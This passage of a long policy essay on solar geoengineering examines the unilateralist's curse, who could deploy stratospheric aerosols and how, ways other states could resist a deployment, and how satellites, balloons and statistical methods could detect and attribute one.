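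A government can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if all the other governments decline, so it should ask what deployment would be worth in that case. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the evidence, V\* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two governments estimate it with errors that also have a standard deviation of 1. A government whose estimate is 0.54 should first halve it to 0.27, because extreme estimates are more often due to error than to extreme true values. It should then lower the result further, because its choice matters only if the other government's estimate was below the threshold for acting. If that threshold is also 0.54, this second correction brings the expected value down to zero.

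The best threshold for two governments is 0.54, whereas if only one government could deploy, it should act on any estimate above zero. For N governments, the best threshold T maximises the integral of V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] over all values V, where P(V) is the prior probability of each value and the bracketed term is the chance that at least one estimate exceeds T. For four governments, T is about 1. Using that threshold instead of zero cuts the chance that at least one of the four carries out a deployment worth −1 from 50% to about 9%, but raises the chance that all four pass up a deployment worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%.

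Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this way. The calculation requires a guess at how many others could act, and the effects of SAI do not reduce neatly to a single number. They therefore suggest that actors could keep their own opinions but let a group or an institution decide. For five governments, the same model gives these error rates:

| Rule | Deploys when V\* is −1 | Fails to deploy when V\* is +1 |
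|---|---|---|
| Any one state may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One designated state decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| States average their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Any one state may block | 0.01% | 58% |

Letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide for the whole group works much better than letting any member act alone. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of letting the tallest person decide, though they do not expect anyone to adopt this rule. A more realistic precedent is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that a large group of American microbiologists agreed to in 1974. It held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. Deferring to national laws would be less useful for SAI, because the country with the most optimistic view of it would also be the most likely to permit it.

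A vote raises the question of who should take part. Counting only states that could deploy would leave out most of the people affected. It would also skew the result toward deployment, since a state that thought SAI a bad idea would have had less reason to build the aircraft. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that conformity can help already powerful groups coordinate, as when bosses hold a criminal cartel together. A norm of deference among the capable states could similarly strengthen an exclusive club of deployers. Including everyone is also a problem if one state intends to deploy whatever the result, because that state would influence the others' decision without accepting any limit on its own.

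### When one state can block a good step

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem from the first. If a step needs everyone's consent, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a dead god whom the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good.

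A rule that SAI needs unanimous consent would therefore guard very well against a harmful deployment, but it would also usually block a mildly beneficial one. That may be acceptable if a bad deployment would be much worse than a missed good one, or if governments can vote again as the evidence improves. But they might not have long to reconsider if warming were already killing large numbers of people.

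The case for a veto is weaker for small experiments, because even a mistaken one would probably do little physical harm, and wrongly blocking one would deprive every government of evidence. Opponents reply that the main danger of research is political, since it might build momentum towards deployment. If they are right, the curse applies to research too, because any of many laboratories could start it.

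Voters may also behave differently when they know the rule is unanimity. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, model jurors who realise that their vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. A doubtful juror may take this as evidence of guilt and vote to convict as well. Unanimity can then produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person. A government with a veto might similarly suppress its doubts about SAI because it assumes all the others have good reasons to approve. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, defends the rule by adding mistrials and communication among jurors to the model. This version seems closer to a treaty negotiation, since states could talk before voting and vote again after a failed vote.

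### Would governments correct for the curse anyway?

The high error rates in the first table apply to governments that act on their own estimate and ignore what the others' inaction implies. Rational governments would take that inaction into account. If the others are following their own estimates and none has deployed, they must all think deployment is a bad idea, so a government that favors it should hesitate. But if every government reasons this way and holds back regardless of its estimate, the others' inaction is no evidence of what they think, and the government that favors deployment again has a reason to act.

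Actors can reduce the unilateralist's curse by acting on a favourable estimate only some of the time, as Bostrom and colleagues explain in their working paper. In their example, each actor sees a green or red light that is right 75% of the time. With fifteen actors, and good and bad outcomes equally likely and equally important, each should act on a green light only about 15% of the time. This lowers the chance that someone deploys when deployment would be harmful from 99% to about 43%, but raises the chance that no one deploys when it would be beneficial to about 18%. Perfectly rational actors who cannot communicate would therefore still make many mistakes, far more than if the fifteen decided by majority vote.

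Experiments also suggest that most people do not reason this way without help. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) describes a game in which a computer draws a ball from a jar of seven red and three blue, and a committee of three guesses its colour by majority vote. One member is a human, and the other two are computers, one that always votes red and one that votes for the true colour. The human's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so the human should always vote blue. About 15% of participants did.

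When participants learned the computers' votes before casting their own, about three-quarters of those whose vote mattered chose correctly. Only 20% did so in the original game, even after practising that version. Stating in the instructions that the vote would count only if the computers disagreed helped more, raising the share to 54%. Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, link the same failure to overbidding in auctions, the problem that gave the unilateralist's curse its name.

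A government considering SAI would be in a somewhat better position, because it could see that the other capable states had not deployed it and would have analysts to consider why. But their inaction would be hard to interpret. They might think SAI is harmful, fear being blamed, or hope that another state will pay for it. An optimistic government could easily convince itself that one of the last two explanations was right.

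### Shared climate models

The model also assumes that governments' errors are independent, but governments would rely on much of the same science. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the code ancestry of 167 climate models and found that many share code, which makes their projections statistically dependent. The three largest families account for about 70% of the models in the latest major international comparison, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024). The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes points out in *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles* that whether agreement between models indicates robustness depends on how independent they are.

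Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also weaken its remedies. Suppose again that there are five governments and V\* is −1, but that half the variance in their errors comes from a common source. The chance that at least one deploys by mistake falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority mistakenly votes to deploy rises from 3% to about 11%. If the governments shared all their errors, both figures would be 16%, the same as for a single government.

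Actual errors probably lie in between. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) compares how detailed cloud simulations and global models respond to stratospheric aerosols, and finds that differences in how clouds affect radiation reduce confidence in the projections. Two governments using different models could therefore reach different conclusions about tropical rain. They could also use the same model and disagree about how much a lost harvest matters or how long a programme would survive, and better climate science would not settle those questions.

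### Existing institutions and the historical record

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks that society already controls the curse in many cases. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong suggests that most cities could afford to start a geoengineering project, but thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. He expects international negotiations to bring governments' estimates together, as they have for pollution.

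Pollution is a weak precedent for SAI, as Armstrong partly concedes. A country that gives up on emissions talks can only cut its own pollution, whereas one that loses patience with SAI talks could start cooling everyone. Armstrong also says existing safeguards are least reliable for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. His example of all three is future AI, but SAI fits about as well.

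Another objection is that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues had acknowledged the problem in 2013, writing that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called "embarrassing for our argumentation".

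Several of these cases fall outside the model. Tubman and Schindler were defying people who did not share their idea of the common good, so the two sides were hardly well-meaning people with different estimates. Galileo published a claim that others could check and reject, but nobody could opt out of the cooling caused by SAI. SAI is more like another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the release of a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, the landowner who released them, reportedly expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

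Bostrom and colleagues also reply that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting an excessive tendency to conform. If that tendency persists, removing the curse without also reducing conformity could make things worse. This argument matters more for geoengineering research than for deployment. The few researchers who defied the old taboo on the subject may have brought the amount of research closer to the right level. A government that deployed SAI against the judgement of nineteen others would be risking far more on its own estimate.

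## Who could deploy and who could stop them

In the free-driver model, any eager state can set the world's temperature, and the unilateralist's curse grows with the number of states able to act. How much either problem matters in practice depends on who could deploy SAI and sustain it against opposition. Early cost estimates made this look easy. The World Economic Forum, in *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013), reported that a small fleet of aircraft could offset about half of the warming to date for $1 to 2 billion a year, which dozens of governments could afford.

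Horton, Smith and Keith set a harder test by asking who could cool the planet by 1°C by 2050, compared with a world without SAI, while acting alone and against strong opposition. They call this a PLUS deployment, for planetary, large-scale, uninterrupted and speedy. It would cool the planet by about half a degree per decade, more than twice as fast as the world is now warming. They do not think it sensible, but they chose it because some influential commentators have something similar in mind and because it is at the outer limit of what seems politically realistic.

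### Aircraft and bases

To spread around the globe, the gas has to enter the stratosphere over the tropics or subtropics, where the stratosphere begins at its highest altitude. Aircraft would have to carry heavy loads to about 20 km and keep their engines burning in very thin air, which no existing aircraft can do. A PLUS deployment would use 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year (2 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide) and need a fleet of between just under a hundred and several hundred planes. Wake Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* assumes a start in 2035 and three successive generations of newly designed tankers.

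Few companies can design large airframes or their engines. Horton, Smith and Keith trace these companies to ten countries: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. Aerospace firms rely so heavily on their governments for orders and finance that they would be very unlikely to build a fleet for solar geoengineering without official support. This also makes it less likely that a "Greenfinger", the political scientist David Victor's name for a billionaire who appoints himself protector of the planet, could act alone.

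The number of states that could deploy without help may be closer to five than to the ten the paper lists, at least at first. According to the paper's inventory, only the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany have leading makers of both airframes and engines, and France and Germany share Airbus. Britain and Japan are on the list for their engine makers, and Canada, India and Brazil for their airframe makers. India, for example, would have to develop suitable engines or buy them from a foreign company that answers to its home government. Having fewer states able to act alone would also weaken the unilateralist's curse.

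The fleet would also need airfields at low latitudes in both hemispheres. Six of the ten states have access to them now, and India may be close enough to the equator to fly from its own territory. Germany, Japan and Canada would have to find hosts. Horton, Smith and Keith treat this as a minor obstacle, but some of the access they count is insecure. China's depends on its investments in other countries, and Russia's on a base in Syria and the Wagner Group's presence in Africa. An opponent that could not persuade Beijing or Moscow to stop might still persuade a host country to deny them its airfields.

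Cost is a barrier for fewer states than engineering is, unless the deployer wants a better material than sulphur. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) estimates that a full-scale programme using manufactured solid particles would cost about $100 billion a year, mostly for making the particles. That is several times the usual estimate for sulphur, and few governments could sustain it. In November 2026, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* reported a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

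### The two-power argument

A deployer would also have to withstand other states' efforts to stop it, and Horton, Smith and Keith think only the United States and China could. They rely on the political scientist Jennifer Lind's comparison of today's powers with those of the Cold War. In 2023, adjusted for price differences between countries, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion, America's $27 trillion and India's $13 trillion. Lind reasons that China must be a superpower today if the Soviet Union was one in 1970, when its economy was only 45% as large as America's.

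If India started a PLUS deployment over the objections of both superpowers, China could stop exporting the ingredients that India's drug industry depends on. It could also press Russia, which increasingly needs Chinese support, to hold back spare parts for India's armed forces. Either superpower could attack India's digital networks. Horton, Smith and Keith conclude that India would almost certainly have to give up.

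This argument assumes that the world will still have two dominant powers in 2050, which is uncertain. If India's economy grew three percentage points a year faster than America's, it would catch up in about 25 years, just as the PLUS deployment reached its target. Even now, the world has only one superpower if power is measured by military spending instead of economic output. China spends about a third as much as the United States, and the gap between them is wider than the gap between China and third-placed Russia.

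The more serious difficulty is that the United States and China have to agree. India would struggle to sustain a programme that both opposed, but rivals often protect a partner from each other. An American government that wanted cooling without the blame for it might let India go first. Even agreement does not guarantee success. Both countries voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme, and North Korea built the weapons anyway. SAI would be harder to sustain under such pressure, since the aircraft would have to fly in the open for decades, but the example suggests that "almost certainly" is too strong when the deploying government thinks its survival is at stake.

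### Antarctica, fallout and copper needles

Horton, Smith and Keith test their argument on three Cold War disputes over activities that could harm areas all countries share. In the first, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted scientific research in Antarctica to continue. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the proposed treaty would set those claims aside without settling them. Argentina, Chile and Australia resisted the wording on claims until the Soviet Union tacitly accepted it and the United States pressed them to agree. Research went ahead under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. This is fairly weak evidence about SAI, because the objectors were worried about their territorial claims and did not oppose the research.

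The second case is nuclear testing in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning it in 1963, and nearly a hundred other countries signed before the treaty took effect. France and China refused to sign. After protests and lawsuits by Australia and New Zealand, France announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground, and China followed in 1980. The United States had secretly helped the French to test underground, and it probably helped the Chinese as well.

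Joint opposition eventually succeeded, as Horton, Smith and Keith argue, but France held out for eleven years and China for seventeen. Eleven years of SAI deployment at the PLUS rate would cool the planet by about 0.55°C, enough to make a sudden stop dangerous. France and China could also keep their weapons and test them underground. A country using SAI to prevent lethal heat would have no such substitute, though other states could offer money for adaptation or a share in decisions about a joint programme.

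In the third case the superpowers disagreed. Project West Ford was an American plan to put a belt of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles in orbit to reflect military radio signals. Astronomers objected, and the Soviet Union proposed that states should be able to veto one another's space experiments. In 1962 the Soviets threatened to destroy the belt by launching needles in the opposite direction. The United States evidently did not believe the threat and launched successfully in May 1963. The two sides later accepted a French compromise, which obliged states to consult others before a potentially harmful experiment but gave no state a veto. By then communications satellites were making the needles obsolete.

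One case for each of three predictions is a weak test, and Horton, Smith and Keith call their conclusions provisional. They also could not say which side either superpower would take, because in 2025, when the paper was written, neither had an official position on solar geoengineering. If neither cared much, the other capable states would have far more freedom.

### Small starts, polar flights and coalitions

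The two-power finding applies only to a fast and very large deployment. Horton, Smith and Keith accept that all ten of the states they consider could begin with much less. By the Royal Society's estimates, half a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would cool the planet by 0.03 to 0.06°C, which is less than the ordinary variation in its temperature from one year to the next. The operator could argue that it was causing no significant harm abroad, and the superpowers might not think a programme of that size worth a confrontation. Once the programme was running, each increase would look small compared with its existing size. I think this is a more likely route to unilateral SAI than a sudden PLUS deployment.

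Flying nearer the poles would remove the need for a new aircraft, because the stratosphere begins lower there, within reach of modified versions of existing large jets. In a 2025 paper, *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft*, Alistair Duffey and colleagues simulated injecting 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year at about 13 km, near 60° north and 60° south, during each hemisphere's spring and summer. This cooled the simulated planet by about 0.6°C. Each tonne produced only about a third of the cooling it would have produced at high altitude in the subtropics, so the method needs far more sulphur for the same cooling and causes more pollution when the particles come down.

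An operator in a hurry might accept the drawbacks of injecting aerosols at 60 degrees north and south. But the 60th parallel south crosses no land, and the nearest large airports are in southern Chile and Argentina. A northern country would need permission from Chile or Argentina to use them, or it would have to inject only in the north and risk causing drought in the Sahel. Either way, it would need spare parts from the company that built its jets.

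Wake Smith has studied a narrower plan to cool the polar regions. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) reports that one fleet could serve both poles, because the polar winter is dark and the aircraft could follow the summer. Smith still thinks that only the largest economies could pay for it. Fewer than 1% of people live in the zones where the aerosol would go, so he expects much less direct risk to humanity than from a global programme, but he told SciTechDaily that deliberate cooling would concern everyone.

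Countries that could not deploy SAI alone could also do so as a coalition. Horton, Smith and Keith exclude outside help by definition, because almost any state could deploy SAI with the right partners. A group of hot, poor countries that included India or Brazil could combine an aerospace industry with runways in both hemispheres. It would be harder to punish than one country and would have a better moral claim, but it might also be harder to hold together. Andreoni models small coalitions and their climate effects together, and finds trade-offs between how well SAI works and how stable the arrangement behind it is.

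### A hundred million balloons

Private individuals could in principle deploy solar geoengineering without aircraft. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider a campaign in which large numbers of people release small balloons. Hobbyists already launch balloons that cost $25 to $50 and carry 5 to 10 kg to altitudes above 20 km. An earlier version of the paper, *Governance of Highly Decentralized Nonstate Actors*, estimates that a hundred million balloons a year, each releasing about 10 kg of sulphur dioxide, would lower the global temperature by about 0.1°C the following year. At $5 per kilogram, this would cost about $5 billion, roughly four times as much per tonne as a fleet of aircraft.

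The main reason to doubt that people could do this with balloons is the number they would need. A hundred million a year is about 270,000 a day, and a whole degree of cooling would take ten times as many. Lifting enough gas for a noticeable effect would require more helium than the world now produces, although another lifting gas might work. Someone would also have to coordinate when and where people launched, because badly distributed releases could be useless or harmful. Authorities or hackers could attack the website used to coordinate the launches.

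Reynolds and Wagner compare enforcement to that of laws against illegal drugs, which people still produce and ship by the ton despite treaties against them. The comparison works better for a few thousand balloons than for a hundred million, because drug dealers make a profit, whereas each balloonist would pay for a cooling too small to notice. A small campaign could still matter as civil disobedience meant to push governments to act. A vulnerable government might also fail to enforce a ban because it welcomed the cooling.

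### Pressure and force

States that wanted to prevent a deployment would do best to act early. SRM360, in *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, expects a specialised fleet to take many years to develop, which leaves time for bargaining, export controls and sanctions. Pressure becomes harder to use once the programme has masked substantial warming, because stopping it would cause a termination shock. A deployer that kept the programme going for its first decade or two could argue that its opponents had more to fear from stopping it than from letting it continue.

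To deter a country, sanctions also have to harm it more than the warming does, which may be impossible for the most vulnerable countries. Hartzmark and Shue suggest that a credible threat to deploy from such a country might lead others to coordinate their own deployment first. This would take the decision away from the most desperate state, but that state would still benefit from having made the threat.

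Powerful states, by contrast, have much more at stake in their relations with other countries, so according to SRM360's *Unilateral deployment*, constraints on them should weaken the incentive to act alone. The United States, for example, could withstand sanctions over SAI, but it would have to weigh the benefit of cooling against damage to its trade and alliances.

The programme would be technically simple to attack, because it would depend on a few hundred large, slow aircraft at known bases. But six of the ten capable states have nuclear weapons, and three others, Germany, Japan and Canada, are American allies. Brazil is the only one that another power could bomb without risking nuclear retaliation or a war with the United States. An attacker would also have to keep the operator from rebuilding the programme, and the attacker's own population would feel the warming that returned once the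 programme stopped.

Horton, Smith and Keith doubt that SAI alone would cause a war between the United States and China. They worry more that it would add to existing disputes. Orders for special aircraft could become part of the trade war, high-altitude engines could become part of the technology race, and a remote airfield built for tankers could look like a military base. A disagreement over cooling might then set off a conflict that had several other causes.

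### Warming the planet back up

An opponent could try to cancel the cooling instead of attacking the aircraft. Andy Parker, Joshua Horton and David Keith examined two ways to do this in a 2018 paper, *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*. The first, which they call countervailing, is to add something that warms the climate, such as a powerful greenhouse gas. The second, neutralising, is to remove the aerosol or make it less effective, for instance by injecting a substance that reacts with the droplets.

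Countervailing is a poor remedy for many of the states that might want one. If one country cooled the planet with SAI and another released a greenhouse gas to warm it again, the temperature could return to where it started, but the warming would not restore all the lost rainfall. This might satisfy a cold country that wanted its warmth back, but not one whose monsoon had weakened. A long-lived gas would also keep warming the planet after the aerosol had gone.

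Heyen and his co-authors nevertheless thought that the threat of counter-intervention might persuade a free driver to negotiate. In their game, which they explain in a commentary for LSE, two countries or blocs want different temperatures and first decide whether to join a treaty. The result is a clash of opposing interventions, a moratorium, or joint deployment, depending on how far apart the two sides' preferences are.

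The table adds free driving and a moratorium to Lehmann's earlier example, in which one state wants 2 degrees of cooling and the other wants 1 degree of warming.

| Outcome | Loss to state wanting cooling | Loss to state wanting warming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving, with no means of countering | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Clash of cooling and warming | 7.3 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| Moratorium | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
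| Joint deployment of a third of a degree | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

Both states prefer either agreement to a clash, but they disagree about which agreement is better. The moratorium also works only if the second state opposes cooling fairly strongly. If that state wanted half a degree of cooling instead of a degree of warming, the first would lose 2.8 in a clash and 4.0 under a moratorium, so it would prefer the clash.

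The free driver might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would leave the other state worse off. Suppose the free driver has already cooled the planet by 1 degree. If the other state cancels this with a degree of warming, its loss at first falls from 5.0 to 3.0, which makes the threat look credible. But the free driver then adds more cooling, the other state adds more warming, and both end up in the clash, where the other state loses 6.3. A free driver that expects its opponent to think this far ahead may go ahead anyway, much as the United States did with its copper needles. Either side could also misjudge the other, as the students in Bologna did.

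Counter-geoengineering would also do little for the weakest states. To alter the stratosphere against a free driver's wishes, a country would need much the same aircraft and ability to withstand pressure as the free driver has. Most states that could build such a deterrent could already deter a free driver by other means.

### Solar geoengineering as a security question

By 2026, analysts were increasingly treating SAI as a matter of national strategy. The American Council for Capital Formation, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to lead SAI research and regulation, and warned of strategic risks if China advanced first. According to the newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026), the council wanted both federal funding and international governance to make unilateral deployment less likely.

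Those two aims could easily conflict. An American programme justified by fear of China would give China a reason to start one. Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), drawing on a report in *Wired*, describes the same problem in a simulation at Queen Mary University of London. Scientists, military officers and former officials played governments, companies and campaign groups in scenarios set in the present, 2027 and 2028. The American and Chinese teams rejected any rule that might limit their own research or help the other side. After reports of suspicious research flights, they accused each other and abandoned the talks. Some of the suspicions were unfounded, but delegates left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes. News of climate disasters barely changed their positions, and the exercise ended without an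 agreement.

The organisers said that the simulation was not a forecast, and people playing a government for a day can walk out without facing the consequences a real government would. But the simulation does show that mistrust could start a race even when neither side has a programme.

European institutions have approached the subject more as outsiders who need to prepare. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection for the Carnegie Endowment's European centre, sees states and companies increasingly seeking a strategic edge and urges Europe to monitor what they do. The collection tries to identify the interests of particular countries and industries from public information, because most have not yet settled on a position. *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) gives officials four scenarios set in 2036 for testing possible rules.

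A government could want SAI for prestige as well as security. Horton (2026) argues in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics* that a conspicuous programme few countries could match would display its owner's power, as other exclusive technologies have done. A government that wanted SAI partly for this reason would have a motive to make it larger than the climate required, and little interest in the small, shared programme that other states might be most willing to accept.

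## Detecting and attributing a deployment

Other states can bargain with a deployer or pressure it only if they know that someone is injecting aerosols and who it is. A government seeking compensation for a harvest lost to drought would also have to show that the injections caused the drought. This would be by far the hardest of the three to prove, because rainfall varies so much naturally.

### Measuring the aerosol layer

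Satellites measure stratospheric aerosols in three main ways, which Bhartia, McCormick and Loughman (2015) described in a survey of the instruments then in orbit. Solar occultation instruments measure how much the layer dims the Sun as it rises or sets behind the atmosphere. They are accurate but take only two readings per orbit. Limb-scattering instruments measure sunlight the layer scatters sideways, and cover the whole sunlit side of the Earth. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the light that comes back. It works at night, shows the height of the layer and can distinguish ice clouds from sulphate.

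According to the technical annex of *From Particles to Policy*, occultation can detect a change of 0.0001 to 0.001 in optical depth, a measure of how much light the layer blocks. Pinatubo raised global optical depth to about 0.15, so the detectable change corresponds very roughly to 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide spread around the world. Injecting even the larger amount every year would cool the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree.

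But a change in the layer need not have a human cause. The Raikoke eruption of 2019 released far more sulphur dioxide than that, and a few months later smoke from bushfires rose as high as 35 km, as *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020) describes. Simulations of SAGE III, an occultation instrument on the International Space Station, suggest a safer threshold, since they indicate that it could detect a steady 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. By the Royal Society's estimates, that would cool the planet by 0.13 to 0.25°C. The simulations tested no smaller amount, so the true limit may be lower.

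Several clues help distinguish SAI from natural events. Smoke absorbs much more sunlight than sulphate does. An eruption is hard to miss from the ground, and its aerosol soon fades, whereas a deployer would keep renewing the layer. A secret deployment would be hardest to detect if it began just after a large eruption, when observers would already expect extra sulphate.

Measuring the sunlight that the whole planet reflects is much less sensitive than occultation. SAI might change the energy balance by 0.1 to 1 watt per square metre, against a constantly varying background of 100 to 250. The annex puts the detection threshold at 0.7 watts per square metre or more, equivalent to about 5 million tonnes of manufactured particles a year. A system to measure reflected sunlight would cost $1 to 3 billion, compared with $150 to 300 million for occultation.

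Researchers disagree about how worrying the gaps are. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) try to dispel the fear of covert deployment by describing two methods that civilians in uninvolved countries could use to detect a programme well before it harmed them. The European Space Agency (ESA), however, concluded from a workshop on monitoring that the present observing system is insufficient for detecting uncoordinated deployment or experiments below a certain size. Reflective, an organisation that plans SAI research, still lists the smallest detectable injection at each place and time as something to work out.

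These positions differ less than they seem to, because a programme large enough to change the climate would probably be detected if the satellites keep working, while a test of a few hundred tonnes might not be. Better instruments could make small tests easier to detect. In *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026) simulated a proposed satellite that would detect infrared radiation from sulphur dioxide and sulphate, including from very weak injections.

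### The American early-warning network

The United States began building a system to find smaller releases after Congress funded the work in 2020. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's (NOAA) *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (2024), which reproduces a *New York Times* report, describes how NOAA would find an unusual plume, a NASA aircraft would carry instruments to it, and Sandia National Laboratories would estimate where it came from.

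NOAA's part relied on balloons that rose to about 27 km. Each carried a box weighing under 3 kg that drew in air and shone a laser through it, counting and sizing the particles by the light they scattered. The boxes cost about $15,000 each, and staff recovered most of them for reuse. The balloons flew every few weeks from Boulder, Colorado, and less often from Alaska, Hawaii, New Zealand, Réunion and Antarctica. NOAA had just made its first launch from Suriname and hoped to add Palau. The whole programme cost less than $1 million a year.

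Scientists need a baseline of normal readings before they can recognize an unusual one. NOAA wanted regular launches from seven sites for three to five years so that it could confidently identify a suspicious increase. In late 2024, the United States was still years from being able to detect a solar geoengineering effort.

If a balloon found something, NOAA planned to mount a sulphur dioxide detector on a WB-57, a NASA research plane that can fly above 18 km. The detector can measure one part per trillion. That concentration throughout the entire stratosphere would amount to only one or two thousand tonnes of gas, so the main problem is getting the plane to the right air in time. NOAA expected to need up to three weeks to get it airborne, by which time much of the gas from a single release would have turned into sulphate. A continuing programme would be easier to detect because it would keep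 supplying fresh gas.

The public description of this effort dates from December 2024, and it is unclear how much has survived later cuts to American science budgets. ESA has since listed shrinking US observing programmes and satellite missions among the risks to monitoring. Other countries could take over the balloons cheaply, but replacing satellites would take longer. Reflective's *Satellite Observational Infrastructure* estimates that a new system would take more than five years from its first large funding, although one replacement instrument could be working in three and a half years. An ESA project report cites a recommendation that the European Union invest in its own ability to detect undeclared deployment anywhere in the world.

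### Tracing the source

Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory with long experience of detecting foreign bomb tests, used data from Pinatubo to build an algorithm that traces an observed plume back through the winds to estimate how much material entered the stratosphere, and when and where. Pinatubo was an easy test because the eruption was huge and the amount, place and time were already known. Small releases from moving aircraft would be harder to trace, and within weeks or months the winds would blend them into a band around the planet.

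Sulphate also reveals less about its source than nuclear fallout does. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive isotopes that have no natural source, but a sulphate droplet from a tanker aircraft is much like one from a volcano. Even a perfect reconstruction of the sulphate's path would show only where it was released, which may not identify the operator, who might be flying from a host country or over the open ocean.

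SRM360's *Facts and Myths* notes that large-scale deployment would need infrastructure that others could observe, which would add to the evidence from the atmosphere. The fleet and bases of a PLUS deployment would be so conspicuous that foreign intelligence services would probably identify the operator before the first full year of flights. Anonymity is more plausible for small tests and for a campaign of many small balloons, whose plumes would have no single origin.

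### How many years of data

Scientists detect a change in the climate by comparing the signal, here the effect of SAI, with the noise of natural variation. If the signal is s and the noise has a year-to-year standard deviation of σ, averaging n years of data reduces the noise to σ/√n. Reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, a common standard for a clear detection, therefore takes n = (3σ/s)² years. The table shows n for some illustrative values of s and σ.

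| Quantity | Typical yearly variation | Effect of SAI | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.1°C | 0.3°C | 1 |
| Global temperature | 0.1°C | 0.1°C | 9 |
| Regional temperature | 0.5°C | 0.3°C | 25 |
| Regional rainfall | 15% | 15% | 9 |
| Regional rainfall | 15% | 5% | 81 |

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the full effect appears at once, that each year is independent of the last, and that scientists know exactly what the climate would have done without SAI. But warm years tend to come in runs, and greenhouse warming continues during deployment. According to *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009), natural variability and the climate's complex, delayed responses fundamentally limit what a short or small test could reveal.

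SAI's effect on regional rainfall is hard to identify because it is often small compared with natural variation, which is large. Averaging over the whole globe cancels much of that variation, since a wet year in one place coincides with a dry year in another, but this doesn't work for a single river basin. El Niño can also shift rainfall by more than SAI would, and climate models disagree about which regions would become drier.

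Statistical methods can shorten the time needed to detect a deployment by using many measurements at once. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) summarises earlier studies that trained computer programs on simulated climates. One program could detect whether SAI was under way from land temperatures alone after about five years. Another could identify, within about two years, which of seven latitudes a lone, uncoordinated deployer was using.

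Petchetti and Visioni tried a harder problem, which was to tell five injection patterns apart. Each pattern started in 2035 and gradually lowered warming from about 1.5°C to 1.0°C over ten years. The model had simulated each pattern three times, so they trained a classifier on temperature, rainfall and sea ice from two of the runs and tested it on the third. It became reliable after 8 to 14 years, depending on the data it used, and was right up to 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Global temperature was almost useless because every pattern had the same temperature target. Regional rainfall alone seemed to separate the patterns after 20 years, but that result was not statistically secure after they corrected for the number of tests.

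The contrast between two years and a decade matters for unilateral action because a clumsy programme that injected at a single latitude would leave a distinctive pattern, while a careful one would be harder to identify from its effects. All these results come from simulations, though, and Petchetti and Visioni used only one climate model, so identification could take longer in the real world. Measuring the aerosol directly would usually be a quicker way to find out where somebody is injecting.

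### Blame for droughts and floods

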